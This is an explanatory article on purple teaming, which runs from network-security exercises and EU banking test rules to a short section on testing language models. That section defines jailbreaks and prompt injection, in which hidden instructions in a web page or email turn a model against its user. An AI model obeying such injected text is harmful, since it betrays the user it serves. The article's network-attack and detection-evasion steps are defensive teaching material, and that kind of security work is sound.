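# Purple teaming: from network security to generative AI and open model releases

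## From penetration tests to joint exercises

Purple teaming is a security practice in which the people who simulate attacks on a system work together with the people who defend it. The attackers share each attack as it happens, the defenders check whether they noticed it, and both sides then improve the defence and test again. Security staff call the attackers the red team and the defenders the blue team, so the combined practice is called purple. Companies and governments developed it on ordinary computer networks. Meta borrowed the name in December 2023 for Purple Llama, its set of open safety tools for generative AI, and some researchers who test language models now also use the word.

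### Attackers and defenders

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and it usually ends in a report of the flaws the testers found. The idea is almost as old as the shared computer. In June 1965 the System Development Corporation, a US government contractor, hosted a conference where participants heard that one of its employees had easily undermined the safeguards on the company's computer. The participants asked for proper studies of how to break such protections. By the 1970s the US government and its contractors were sponsoring "tiger teams" of friendly intruders, who got into almost every system they tried.

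The colours have a separate origin. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up formal red teams to catch oversights like those that had let the attacks through. The term has a narrower sense in computer security, where a red team is a group of people, or now sometimes a program, that attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses.

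A tester hired by a company might email a fake invoice to someone in the accounts department. When that person opens it, the tester gains control of their laptop. The tester then looks up group memberships in the company's directory to find an administrator account, guesses its password, and reaches the payroll server with PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running commands on another machine. The tester copies one harmless record as proof and writes a report. The exact steps of the attack, down to the commands typed, are the attacker's procedure.

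The blue team prevents, detects and responds to attacks. For detection it relies on rules that raise an alert when logged activity meets a set condition, such as PsExec starting on a laptop in accounts. Gunter Ollmann, then a security executive at Microsoft, describes the blue team in CircleID's *The Purple Team Pentest* (2016) as the front-line staff who read the logs, answer the tickets and deal with each threat as it appears on their shift. He adds that the people who commission a penetration test and read its report are usually a separate, more senior group that advises the business.

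In a full red team exercise, nobody warns the blue team, and the attackers try to stay hidden as a real intruder would.

### Why separate teams disappointed

The defenders could learn very little from the payroll test even if it went perfectly. The report would list the guessable password but might well leave out the directory queries. *Purple teaming*, by the consultancy Crowe, explains that such queries can pass for normal network behaviour and so don't count as a finding. Yet attackers often use them to seek wider access, and a blue team that knew to look for them could have caught the tester before they reached the payroll server.

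The report also comes late, after the attack is over, and the staff who could have acted on it may not read it. The abstract of SecureAustin's conference talk *Moving the Industry Forward* (2014) criticizes testers for going in, breaking things, writing their report and leaving a mess behind, year after year. Ollmann asks why testers aren't surprised when the same tools work on the same targets twelve months later.

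Chris Gates, a security engineer who had served on a US Army red team, admitted to very rarely putting anything about detection in a report, and to knowing even more rarely whether the defenders had spotted the intrusion. Gates wrote this in the comments under *More on Purple Teaming* (2016), a post on Gates's blog, Carnal0wnage. An anonymous reader replied that government red teams had refused to explain how they got in, even when the request went up to generals.

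Incentives made this worse, because a covert team succeeds by staying hidden and may not be able to reuse any trick it explains. Gates wrote in an earlier post, Carnal0wnage (2016), that separate teams often come to care more about catching or defeating each other than about defending the company. Chris Dale, a penetration tester who teaches for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues in *Red, Blue and Purple Teams* (2019) that a red team's real job is to make its own work harder, so a team that always gets in is not achieving much.

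Antonio Piazza, a red team engineer, saw the same pattern at each of the several companies where he had worked. The company builds a red team, the red team does great work, the blue team falls behind, and managers ask for something "more purple". Piazza thinks the lag may come from workload rather than rivalry, because defenders have to buy, install, learn and tune many tools, while attackers have far fewer things to manage. If he is right, the company is short of defenders' time, and a joint exercise will help only if it uses that time better than reading reports did.

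All of this evidence is testimony, mostly from people who run or sell security tests, and a security company sponsored Dale's paper. None of them counted how many reports went unread. But several of them work on the attacking side and are describing the failings of their own trade, which makes the complaint more credible than if it came only from defenders with a grievance.

Gates's remedy came from working as an in-house attacker at Facebook after having been an outside consultant. Facebook's red team sat within the incident response team, so attackers and defenders answered to the same managers. The exercises served as training for the blue team. A trusted insider could open the malicious email on purpose, and the incident response manager could suppress the first alerts, because the later stages mattered more than the break-in. The final report described the exercise from both the attackers'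 and the defenders' points of view.

For Gates, this differed from ordinary red teaming because it included "a plan to eventually get caught". If the defenders missed the attack, the attackers would deliberately set off an alert so that the defenders could still practice responding. In the payroll example, the red team would run PsExec to see whether the rule fired, then switch to one of several other tools that do the same job, and the blue team would keep widening the rule. A retest repeats an attack, or runs a variant of it, after a fix to see whether the fix works.

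### Where the word came from

The US military had at least partly combined the two jobs some years before the term "purple" appeared. A 2004 Pentagon report, *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, recommends a full cycle of blue, green and red teams. The colours had different meanings there. Blue teams looked for vulnerabilities, green teams trained and assisted, and red teams attacked. By 2008 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, was describing green teams that did much of what a purple team does, helping commanders interpret the results and coordinating the repairs and training.

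An Army case comes closer to purple teaming. Rick Howard recalled in The CyberWire in 2020 that the Army drew up a defensive plan against TITAN RAIN, a campaign of intrusions. The defenders built a copy of the military's unclassified network on a test range in San Antonio and told the in-house red team to attack it using TITAN RAIN's methods. The Army's leaders approved the plan for the real network only after the red team failed to get through.

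The security vendor Plurilock dates the concept of purple teaming to the early 2010s but cites no source. The earliest dated use of the term found is in *Purple Teaming for Success*, which the American testing firm Secure Ideas published on 29 April 2014. The post already describes a recognisable form of purple teaming, in which both teams take part in the assessment at the same time. The red team tells the blue team what it is doing and what to look for, and the blue team uses what it sees to tune its alerts. The post also warns defenders against cheating, for instance by blocking particular addresses just because they know a test is coming.

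More uses followed within months. Secure Ideas (2014) announced a webcast on purple teaming for 13 May, and Tackett (2014) reported on 18 May, in *Comprehensive Testing*, that it had taken place. The SecureAustin talk is from the same year, as is BSidesNashville's *Seeing Purple* (2014), which compared joint security exercises to war games. Class Central's catalogue entry for the recording, *Seeing Purple*, lists Mark Kikta as the speaker. B3ltfac3 (2014) gave a talk, also titled *Seeing Purple*, at another conference on 16 October.

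None of these people claimed to have invented the word. Several of them used it in the same year, so it was probably in circulation before April 2014. Plurilock's date may therefore be right, but no first use can be established. In November 2016 Ollmann couldn't say where the term had come from, and suggested either a marketing intern trying to be clever or a cynical, worn-out tester.

The term "purple teaming" soon drew an objection in the comments on Gates's March 2016 post, where a reader with an army background argued that exercises had always been meant to train both sides, so the new practice was simply red teaming. Gates replied that the Army red team had never cared about teaching anyone to catch it. A third commenter, who had served on Marine and Army red teams before running a defensive operation, was impatient with the terminology and described a weekly routine instead. The commenter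 taught the defenders an attack technique, which they ran on their live network. They then searched their data for traces and, if they found none, built a new indicator to detect the technique.

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, has made the fullest case against the term. In *Purple Team Pentests Mean You're Failing at Red and Blue*, he argues that a red team exists to improve the organisation it attacks, so one that keeps its findings to itself isn't doing its job, and a purple team should be a temporary fix until the sharing resumes. He therefore agrees that the teams should share findings and disputes only the need for a new name. That seems fair, but a red team can share everything in its report and still be too late for the defenders to watch the attack on their own screens as it happens, which is part of purple teaming as Secure Ideas describes it.

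The name became popular, whatever its merits. FIRST's conference talk *Red + Blue = Purple* (2015) presented the approach to incident responders as a way to move beyond penetration tests that leave out malware, social engineering and an intruder's efforts to stay inside. According to *Purple team FAIL!* (Morrow, 2017), Walmart introduced its red team badly, then corrected the mistake by bringing the red and blue teams together. Training providers also adopted the approach, with material such as SANS Institute's *Purple Team Interacting Poster Walkthrough* and the free courses promoted in AttackIQ's *Educating the world about purple team operations for free* (2021). When the testing firm SpecterOps launched a purple team assessment on 27 September 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) called it only the latest company to offer one. Rapid7, another vendor, now describes the format as "open-book", meaning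 that the defenders know about the exercise from the outset and help choose the scenarios.

### From networks to language models

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers adjusted during training. The developer trains the model, and the deployer runs it in a product or service; one company may do both. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user, acting as the attacker, gives the model to make it do what it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the task set by its user, who is usually the victim.

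Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal. Defenders can respond by adding a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks some of them. They can also use adversarial training, which means training the model further on attacks that worked against it, so that it learns to resist them. How much of this a defender can do depends on how people access the model. Users reach a hosted model only through its operator's servers, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it.

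Purple teaming of AI systems tests a model or a product built on one. It is easy to confuse with using AI to test something else. *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense* (2023), for example, suggests that red teams use language models to write phishing messages or generate evasive malware, and then try these out on a company's network under controlled conditions. Here the network is being tested and the model is a tool. When one model writes jailbreaks to try on another, the exercise still counts as testing AI because the target is a model.

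The term "purple teaming" is used more loosely in generative AI than in network security. *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024), a survey of attacks on language models, uses a benchmark by Bhatt and colleagues, which draws on both red and blue team ideas, as its example of purple teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that one person can run alone, without any contact between an attacker and a defender. The same survey describes "green teaming", the search for cases where seemingly unsafe content could do some good, which is unrelated to the Pentagon's green teams.

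The old division of labour between red and blue teams does not always carry over to generative AI either. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, found that the same individuals or units often did both jobs. One participant analysed the test results, wrote the report and sent suggestions for improvement to the departments concerned. Another participant's team monitored an app's data and performance, and met daily to divide up areas for simulated attacks. Such teams do not need to bring red and blue together, but they have fewer outsiders to notice what the people making the fixes have missed.

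## How a purple team exercise runs

The fullest public guide to the method is SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2 (PTEFv2)* (2021). SCYTHE sells software for simulating attacks and gives the guide away. Version 4 (2026) changes how teams score and follow up an exercise, and adds attacks on AI systems to the scope. Jorge Orchilles, who co-wrote version 2 while he was SCYTHE's chief technology officer, has also written guides to purple teaming for the SANS Institute, so agreement between SCYTHE and SANS isn't independent confirmation. The workflow that the software company GitLab has published for its own staff provides a little independent confirmation because it follows almost the same order, though GitLab lists SCYTHE's framework among its resources.

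The participants in an exercise first choose a likely adversary, extract its procedures, and discuss what the defences should do about each one. They then run the attack with the screen shared, look for evidence of it, and write or adjust a detection rule. Finally, they run the attack again and record the result.

This example illustrates the steps with an invented company, exercise and figures. The company is a manufacturer whose managers worry about a criminal group that steals payroll data.

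### Who takes part

A coordinator, often a project manager, runs the exercise, takes notes and follows up on the agreed fixes. Threat intelligence analysts study which attackers are active and how they work. The red team carries out the attack. The blue team usually consists of security operations centre analysts, who watch for alerts; threat hunters, who search the logs for intrusions that raised no alert; and forensic staff, who examine affected machines for traces. A small company may hire outsiders for any of these jobs.

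Managers sponsor the exercise. They approve the budget, choose who attends and, in SCYTHE's plan, free those people from daily work while colleagues cover for them. If Piazza is right that blue teams fall behind because they lack time, an exercise that leaves analysts answering their usual tickets will put them further behind.

### Choosing an adversary and its procedures

The intelligence analysts first identify the company's weak points as an outsider would see them. They then look for adversaries with the intent to attack it, the capability to succeed, and an opportunity, such as a flaw in software the company uses. This gives them a named adversary and a set of reports on how it operates. SCYTHE advises beginners to start with a less sophisticated attacker and work upwards.

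A company without analysts can use a ready-made plan. *Building an Internal Red Team?* (Orchilles and Piazza, 2022) bases a first exercise on a security firm's annual list of the techniques it has seen most often. SCYTHE warns that an exercise is less useful if the adversary doesn't match the threats the company faces. It accepts choosing a famous group because there is plenty of material about it, but only as a fallback.

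Next, the analysts extract the attacker's procedures from the reports and sort them by tactic and technique. A tactic is a goal, such as keeping access to a network, and a technique is a way of reaching it, such as scheduling a task that restarts the attacker's program. Most security teams take their names for tactics and techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit.

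The exercise needs procedures because different commands can carry out the same technique and leave different traces. *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and Purple Team* (Orchilles, 2022), written for SANS, calls procedures the ideal level of intelligence because defenders need that much detail to find out whether they can detect an attack. But published reports often describe only the technique. The red team then has to use generic test commands, and the exercise no longer reproduces what the chosen adversary did.

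Everyone then meets for a tabletop discussion of the procedures on the list. For each one, they write down which tool should block it, which log should record it and who should see an alert. Orchilles and Piazza want managers present because managers and technical staff may expect different things. SCYTHE favours procedures that the company probably logs, because rule writers can work from those logs, and procedures that should already raise alerts, because analysts can practise responding to them.

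A vendor's coverage chart can easily mislead people about which attacks they will block or detect. Tim Wainwright, chief executive of a security consultancy, warns in SRA's *The Road to Benchmarked MITRE ATT&CK Alignment* (2022) that a vendor may show a technique as covered only because its product could take in the relevant log. The manufacturer's staff look at such a chart and predict that they will block or detect eleven of the twelve procedures on their list.

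### Running the attack in the open

The red team writes down every command and rehearses it on spare machines set up like the real targets. Without a rehearsal, a command that fails because of a typing error could be recorded as a success for the defence. The blue team checks that the target machines report to the company's normal monitoring tools. It also opens an incident case in advance, so staff can collect evidence in the usual way, and makes sure nobody wipes or disconnects a target during the exercise. SCYTHE recommends using live systems, or new ones built from the same template, because a bare test machine would reveal little about the company's defences.

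On the day, the coordinator or an analyst introduces the adversary. The red team then shares its screen and runs one procedure, giving the attacking address, the target and the exact time. The team doesn't have to break in first. In their sample plan, Orchilles and Piazza paste the commands into a machine the team already controls, so a strong email filter can't stop the exercise.

The red team can lose the custom tools it relies on for secret work when it works openly with the blue team. SCYTHE prefers to have separate staff for joint exercises, with tools they expect to lose. It admits that many organisations can't afford this, and suggests lending one red team member to the blue team for long enough to prepare an exercise without the secret tools. Another option is to have the blue team promise to write rules only for the attacker's behaviour, not the tool itself, which works if the blue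 team keeps that promise.

The blue team now shares its own screen and follows its normal process. The operations analysts look for alerts. The hunters search the logs for the behaviour, and then for known signs such as a particular file name. The forensic staff may log in to the target machine. For each procedure, the teams record the start time, the outcome and the evidence. ReliaQuest, a security vendor, describes a form that lists the outcomes as "blocked", "detected" and "not detected" and lets both sides attach files.

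Marking an attack as "detected" can overstate the result, because an analyst who has just watched the attack knows which machine and minute to search, and may find a trace that nobody would have looked for on an ordinary day. The fourth version of SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework* addresses this by replacing pass or fail with a score from 0, for no visibility, to 5, for an automated and well-tuned response. A trace that analysts can find only by searching falls between the two.

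### Turning a miss into a rule

A procedure the blue team misses goes to a detection engineer, who writes the team's detection rules. *Purple Teaming and Threat-Informed Detection Engineering* (2022), which Orchilles also wrote for SANS, works through an example. The attacker runs whoami, a Windows program that prints the current user's name, and saves the output in a text file. Intruders run whoami to learn whose account they have taken over.

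The engineer checks whether the logs contain the event. If they don't, no rule can work until the company collects more data. Otherwise, the engineer starts with a broad search for any use of whoami. If hardly anyone at the company runs the program, that search can become the rule. If developers run it every day, the engineer narrows the search, perhaps to cases where the output goes to a file, an unusual program started the command, or the user isn't a developer. The finished rule comes with notes for analysts on what its alerts mean and how to respond.

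The red team then runs the procedure again. Orchilles recommends testing the alert, the response to it and possible ways around it. Repeating the same command tests only the alert. If the rule looks for the file name whoami.exe, an attacker could avoid it by running a renamed copy, which the red team can try within a minute or two. If the copy doesn't trigger the alert, the engineer revises the rule and the red team tries again.

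These repeats are easy to postpone after the exercise because the coordinator has to bring both teams back together for each one. SCYTHE recommends automating them, and although it sells software for this, the advice is sensible.

Some failures need a fix other than a new rule. Version 4 of the framework sorts failures into five types, including gaps in visibility and gaps in process, so that each has an owner. Whoever runs the logging system fixes a missing log, and the manager of the operations centre deals with an alert that nobody answered. The coordinator records the old and new results, the remaining fixes and their owners, and normally sends out the report within two weeks.

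SCYTHE now says that most teams file the report away, the same complaint critics made about penetration tests. Calling an exercise purple doesn't prevent this, but working together lets the teams make and check some repairs before anyone writes a report.

### Measuring the result

The simplest measures are the shares of the procedures run that the defences blocked, alerted on and missed. Coverage is the share blocked or alerted on.

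Measurements of speed need a clear start and finish. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* (updated in 2026) defines time to detection, time to containment and time to eviction. Time to detection runs from a red team action that should trigger an alert until an alert reaches the incident responders. Time to containment runs from the alert until the attacker can take no further action. Time to eviction ends only when the responders have removed every foothold. Adobe also rates the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, because quick detection of a crude attack isn't comparable with quick detection of a subtle one.

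Adobe measures these times during red team operations. An open exercise can still measure how fast the logs arrive and the rule fires, but not, fairly, how fast a person notices, because everyone in the room knows an attack is under way.

The last measure is the number of false alerts, meaning alerts on harmless activity. These have to be counted over days or weeks of normal work, so a team that stops counting when the exercise ends will miss this measure.

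The manufacturer's twelve procedures, all invented for illustration, turn out as follows.

| Procedure | First run | After three new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Email a fake invoice containing malicious code | Blocked | Blocked |
| Get a user to open a script inside a zip file | Alerted | Alerted |
| Download a second program with PowerShell | Alerted | Alerted |
| Run whoami and save the output to a file | Missed | Alerted |
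| List the members of the administrators' group | Missed | Alerted |
| Try five common passwords on an administrator account | Missed | Missed |
| Copy passwords from a laptop's memory | Blocked | Blocked |
| Create a scheduled task from the command line | Missed | Alerted |
| Reach the payroll server with PsExec | Alerted | Alerted |
| Clear the server's event log | Alerted | Alerted |
| Compress the payroll records into one file | Missed | Missed |
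| Upload the file to a file-sharing site | Blocked | Blocked |

On the first run, the defences block three procedures, alert on four and miss five. Coverage is 7 out of 12, or 58%; the staff had predicted 11. The engineer writes rules for whoami, the group listing and the scheduled task. On the retest, the defences block three, alert on seven and miss two, which raises coverage to 10 out of 12, or 83%. The company leaves the other two misses for later because rules for them would cause too many false alarms. Its staff compress files all day, and a rule that fires after five wrong passwords would flag many people returning from holiday.

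A week later the analysts complain about the rule for group listings, because the company's inventory software also lists the administrators' group about 200 times a day. At five minutes per alert, checking these would take nearly 17 hours of work each day.

Nearly all the rule's alerts are false because real attacks are so much rarer than harmless commands. Researchers call this the base-rate problem. If the company logs 200,000 harmless commands a day, the rule wrongly flags only 0.1% of them, but those false alerts still far outnumber the real ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of methods for sorting alerts, cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks.

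The engineer narrows the rule to ignore the inventory software's account when that account acts from its own server. False alerts fall to about four a day. The red team lists the group again from a laptop in the accounts department, and the rule still fires. Coverage stays at 83% after the repair, although the earlier rule was close to unusable. A team that reports only coverage would therefore have no figure showing this improvement, which is one of its most useful pieces of work.

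Narrowing a rule also opens a gap. An intruder who takes over the inventory server can now list the administrators undetected. Commercial rules contain similar exceptions. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), reproduce a rule from the security product Carbon Black for detecting attackers who erase Windows logs. It skips any command containing certain strings found in legitimate use, so an attacker who managed to include one of them would escape detection by that rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate in rule collections and tend to stay there. The manufacturer should therefore record its exception and have the red team test it in a later exercise.

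### The limits of the 83% figure

The 83% figure applies only to the twelve procedures tested, which the staff picked to represent one criminal group. The manufacturer's managers can't conclude from it that they can now stop or spot 83% of all attacks, because the procedures weren't a random sample. Nobody has a complete list of attacker procedures to sample from, so there is no margin of error to calculate.

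Small choices in the test can also change the score. Wainwright notes that one team might test password guessing with 500 attempts and another with five, and that 500 are easier to detect. If the manufacturer had tried 500 and an existing rule had fired, its first score would have been 8 out of 12, or 67%, with the same defences.

Another problem is that each procedure is only one way of carrying out a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes work at MITRE to count these ways, which are called implementations. An attacker can create a scheduled task with the schtasks.exe command, through PowerShell, from an XML file, or by editing the Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, Feffer reports coverage of 2 out of 8, whereas many charts would colour the technique green.

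Feffer also grades each signal by how hard it is for an attacker to avoid (robustness) and how well it separates attacks from normal work (precision). A signal can score well on one and poorly on the other. A rule that looks for one exact file name may raise few false alerts but be trivial to evade, while a rule based on something every attacker must do may raise false alerts constantly.

The manufacturer's new rule for scheduled tasks looks for schtasks.exe. If the red team creates the task through the Registry instead and no alert appears, the score with that variant is 9 out of 12, or 75%. This is a fairer test than repeating the original command, because the engineer wrote the rule after watching that command on a shared screen, and because real attackers can change their methods when one fails. The rise from 58% to 83% is good evidence that the company closed three known gaps, but weak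 evidence about a fourth gap that nobody has tested.

Commercial products show the same weakness on a larger scale. Virkud and colleagues examined the October 2022 detection rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Each product had at least one rule for 48–55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. When the researchers removed low- and medium-risk rules, which busy analysts are less likely to act on, the range fell to 25–26%. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any product, in some cases because the activity takes place outside the customer's machines or looks too much like normal work. Vendors also labelled the same threats as different techniques. The researchers concluded that coverage of ATT&CK is a poor measure of what a product can detect. They studied rules and did not run attacks, so their percentages aren't comparable with the manufacturer's, but the warning about coverage applies to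 both.

A score can still be useful for comparing a company's own results over time. Wainwright recommends running a fixed set of tests every quarter and following the trend. Wainwright's group began with 56 shared test cases so that companies could also compare results with one another. But a team can learn to pass a fixed test. Keeping some tests constant and adding unseen variants each time would reduce that risk.

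In *Running Your First Purple Team Exercise*, Orchilles says that a red team's purpose is to assess how well the blue team prevents and detects attacks, while a purple team's is to improve that prevention and detection. By that standard, the two remaining misses and the troublesome exception are more useful to the manufacturer than the percentage.

### From one exercise to a standing team

The manufacturer's results will go out of date as attackers change their methods and its own systems change. It can organise further work in three ways. It can hold another single exercise, with its own planning and report. It can set up a continuing programme, in which people from the existing teams meet whenever new intelligence arrives to discuss the new procedure, use it in an attack and write rules for it. Or it can create a dedicated team that does this work permanently. According to SCYTHE's *Purple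 Team Exercise Framework V4* (2026), the framework began with exercises inside a single company, and version 3 added the continuing and dedicated models.

The sensible pace for exercises depends on how quickly the defenders can make changes, so more frequent exercises aren't automatically better. Where Piazza saw red teams outpace the defenders, unfixed flaws piled up and relations soured. Wainwright likewise finds that repairs take longer than running a compact set of tests.

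SCYTHE's *Introducing the Purple Team Maturity Model* (2021) set out two scales to help organisations judge their own ability, one for understanding threats and one for understanding detection. Each has three levels. At the first, deployment, a team uses tools that others made. At the second, integration, it combines tools or fits them into its existing systems. At the third, creation, it builds something new. The manufacturer writes its own detection rules but would probably rely on published attack plans, so it would score high on detection and low on threats. SCYTHE would advise it to work on the weaker side, for example by learning to write its own attack procedures.

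Version 4 uses a different model, with a single scale of five levels from ad hoc exercises to a continuous programme guided by intelligence. It grades how well an organisation runs its programme, whereas the 2021 scales grade what its people can do. SCYTHE published the earlier model without data on whether teams at the higher levels stop more attacks, so that model is more useful for planning than for measuring safety.

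The *Test & Evaluation* scale from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense measures things that are easier to check. An organisation gets a higher grade for testing several implementations of a technique, including evasive ones, than for testing only one. The scale also grades how often the organisation runs tests and whether the results lead to changes.

### Four conditions

The method relies on four conditions, whatever the scale of the programme.

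- **A shared system.** The red team has to attack the system that the blue team defends, or a copy with the same software, settings and monitoring. If the manufacturer had tested a laptop without its usual security tools, the results would not have applied to the laptops in accounts.
- **Visible activity.** The defenders need a record of what happened on the system, as well as a view of the red team's screen. The engineer could write the whoami rule only because the company's laptops log the commands that people run.
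- **A defender who can change the system.** Somebody taking part must have the access and the authority to alter a rule, a setting or a log source. When an outside provider runs the monitoring, the company has to secure its cooperation beforehand, or the exercise will end with a list of requests.
- **A retest.** The red team has to be able to run the procedure again on the changed system, and the defenders have to be able to see the result. Without that second run, the manufacturer would have three new rules and no way of knowing whether its coverage was still 58%.

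## Secret tests, joint work afterwards, and what the record shows

The manufacturer's open exercise showed that its PsExec rule fired, but not whether an analyst would have acted on the alert at 4 a.m. on a Sunday. Only an unannounced attack can test that. But a red team can't explain what it is doing while it is hiding, so the defenders learn little until the attack is over.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets rules for secret tests at banks and other financial firms. It explains that the tests are secret because staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than on a normal working day, which changes the result. Defenders who have watched an attack will recognise it the next time, so an organisation that wants to use the same attack both to measure its defences and to learn from it has to hold the secret test first and do the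 joint work afterwards.

### How European banks combine the two

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a common method for these tests, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), in May 2018 and revised it in January 2025. Outside analysts study which criminals or states are likely to attack the bank being tested, and a red team then imitates them against the systems the bank uses every day. A small control team inside the bank manages the test under a code name and keeps it secret from the blue team, while a test manager from the responsible authority follows it.

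The secret phase lasts at least twelve weeks. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal machine, so that one strong defence doesn't take up the whole test. When the phase ends, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red and blue teams each write a report, and the blue team must list the attack steps it detected, with log entries as proof. The two teams then replay the attack and the defence together before starting the purple exercise.

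The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) states that purple teaming "is not intended to replace" the secret phase. The bank must hold the purple exercise within ten weeks after that phase ends, and the two teams choose the topics together. They might discuss with senior managers how the bank would recover from a ransomware attack. They might also attack the live systems in ways the red team had no time for or thought too risky to try in secret.

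Another option is to rerun the attacks that the blue team missed. The ECB's examples include attacks that left no trace in the logs, traces that raised no alert, alerts that analysts handled wrongly, and responses that failed to stop the attackers. An open exercise like the manufacturer's can find missing logs and missing rules, but it is poor at finding alerts that analysts would dismiss, because analysts don't dismiss alerts they have been told to expect. The secret phase can reveal those cases, which the teams can then work on.

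The ECB warns that the blue team may find it hard to stop being defensive and start cooperating. Its members have just learned that their employer let a red team attack the network for three months without telling them.

### When the defenders find out early

A blue team that does its job well can halt a secret test, but the ECB allows joint work during the secret phase only as a last resort, and a single detection isn't enough to justify it. The control team can instead explain the activity with a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or tell the red team to pause until the blue team relaxes. The ECB warns against the common mistake of pausing and then resuming with the same methods the blue team has already caught.

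The control team can propose "limited purple teaming" if the test can't otherwise continue secretly or safely, and the test manager must agree. This might happen if a real attacker strikes during the test, or if the blue team has already called the police or is about to disrupt a critical service in response to the simulated attack.

One form of limited purple teaming, "catch-and-release", suits the final stage of a test, when the blue team keeps blocking the red team's tools and accounts and it is too late to try a different approach. When the blue team finds something suspicious on an agreed set of machines, it asks the red team through a dedicated channel whether the activity is theirs. If it isn't, the bank may have a real intruder. If it is, the blue team can release the machine or account it had isolated, and the attack continues. The blue team has then shown that it can catch the attackers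 at that point, and the bank can still find out what would happen if they got further.

Catch-and-release loses some realism because the blue team knows that a test is under way, though not necessarily what the red team's targets are. In a "war game", the blue team knows the targets too. This format may suit a test that the blue team discovers very early. Time spent on limited purple teaming still counts towards the twelve-week minimum. Two banks can therefore complete the same compulsory test with very different amounts of surprise, although each must disclose any early joint work in its summary for the authority.

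### What EU law requires

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that only the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and its technical standards are legally binding, not TIBER-EU itself. DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo a secret test at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval. The technical standards are in a Commission regulation that entered into force in July 2025. They cover the largest banks and some payment companies, trading venues and insurers, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified.

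The standards follow TIBER-EU closely. Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025) lists compulsory purple teaming among the changes that brought the two into line. The European Commission sets this timetable:

| Step | Time limit in the regulation |
|---|---|
| Secret attack phase | At least 12 weeks |
| Red team's report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the secret phase |
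| Blue team's report | Within 10 weeks of the end of the secret phase |
| Joint replay of the attack and defence | Within 10 weeks of the end of the secret phase |
| Purple exercise | Compulsory, with no separate deadline |
| Summary of findings and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both reports are complete |

The ten-week limit on the purple exercise therefore comes from the ECB's guidance, while the regulation applies that limit to the replay.

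For each weakness, the repair plan must give the cause, the proposed repair and the staff or department responsible. That makes it harder for a bank to file the report away, as SCYTHE complains most teams do. But the bank submits this plan after the replay, and the regulation doesn't require the red team to attack the repaired system. The next compulsory test may be three years away and may use different scenarios.

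The Dutch central bank, DNB, has its own scheme, called Advanced Red Teaming (ART). Its *ART Purple Team Guide* (2026) describes a purple phase as a mandatory part of every test. The shorter version of this phase takes one day, and the longer one often takes two or three. The blue team adjusts its detection rules during the sessions, so the teams can close some gaps immediately. In both schemes, the joint session is compulsory, but repeating the attack later to check the improvements is optional.

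DNB also wants its test managers to tell the blue team that they aren't supervisors and won't report what they see to supervisors. This should make people more willing to admit mistakes. Under the EU rules, a bank has to send its findings and repair plan to the authority, so its staff have more reason to be guarded. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same bank while a test is running.

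### Eight months at a US agency

In July 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a detailed account of a secret test followed by joint work. CISA has legal authority to look for weaknesses in federal agencies' networks without warning them. In 2023 it spent about eight months testing a large civilian agency, which it has not named, in a type of assessment it calls SILENTSHIELD.

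For the first five months, CISA's red team imitated a foreign state's hackers. It gained full control of the agency's Windows network and from there entered a partner organisation's systems. After meeting its goals, the red team tried to get noticed by using a wider and often cruder range of methods. It also left the system logs intact so the defenders could investigate everything later. After five months, the agency still hadn't asked CISA whether any suspicious activity was part of a test, and the red team itself notified the security operations centre.

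CISA says its red team went undetected throughout this phase, but the agency it was testing had plenty of clues. The agency's security software had caught several of the red team's tools, including one in the malicious email that began the Windows break-in, but checking those alerts wasn't always part of the analysts' daily routine. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the network without telling the operations centre. They also investigated on machines that the red team was watching, so the team knew to move.

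In the remaining three months, the red team held weekly discussions with the operations centre, the system administrators and senior technical staff. In SCYTHE's exercise the red team shares its screen, but here CISA withheld details such as the machines and file names it had used, so the defenders couldn't simply copy a file name into a detection rule. They had to reconstruct the intrusion from their own alerts, logs and emails, which the red team helped them combine, so the joint work still tested them to some extent. The red team also proposed new rules and showed why some of the existing ones had failed.

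A new rule would not have fixed many of the problems the teams found. Some logs were missing because hardware had failed or because the agency kept them for only 60 to 90 days. Analysts weren't monitoring one kind of network traffic because they believed their parent organisation was. The operations centre couldn't update rules quickly because different IT groups controlled different tools. The agency also lacked one of the conditions for a useful exercise, a defender with the power to change the system.

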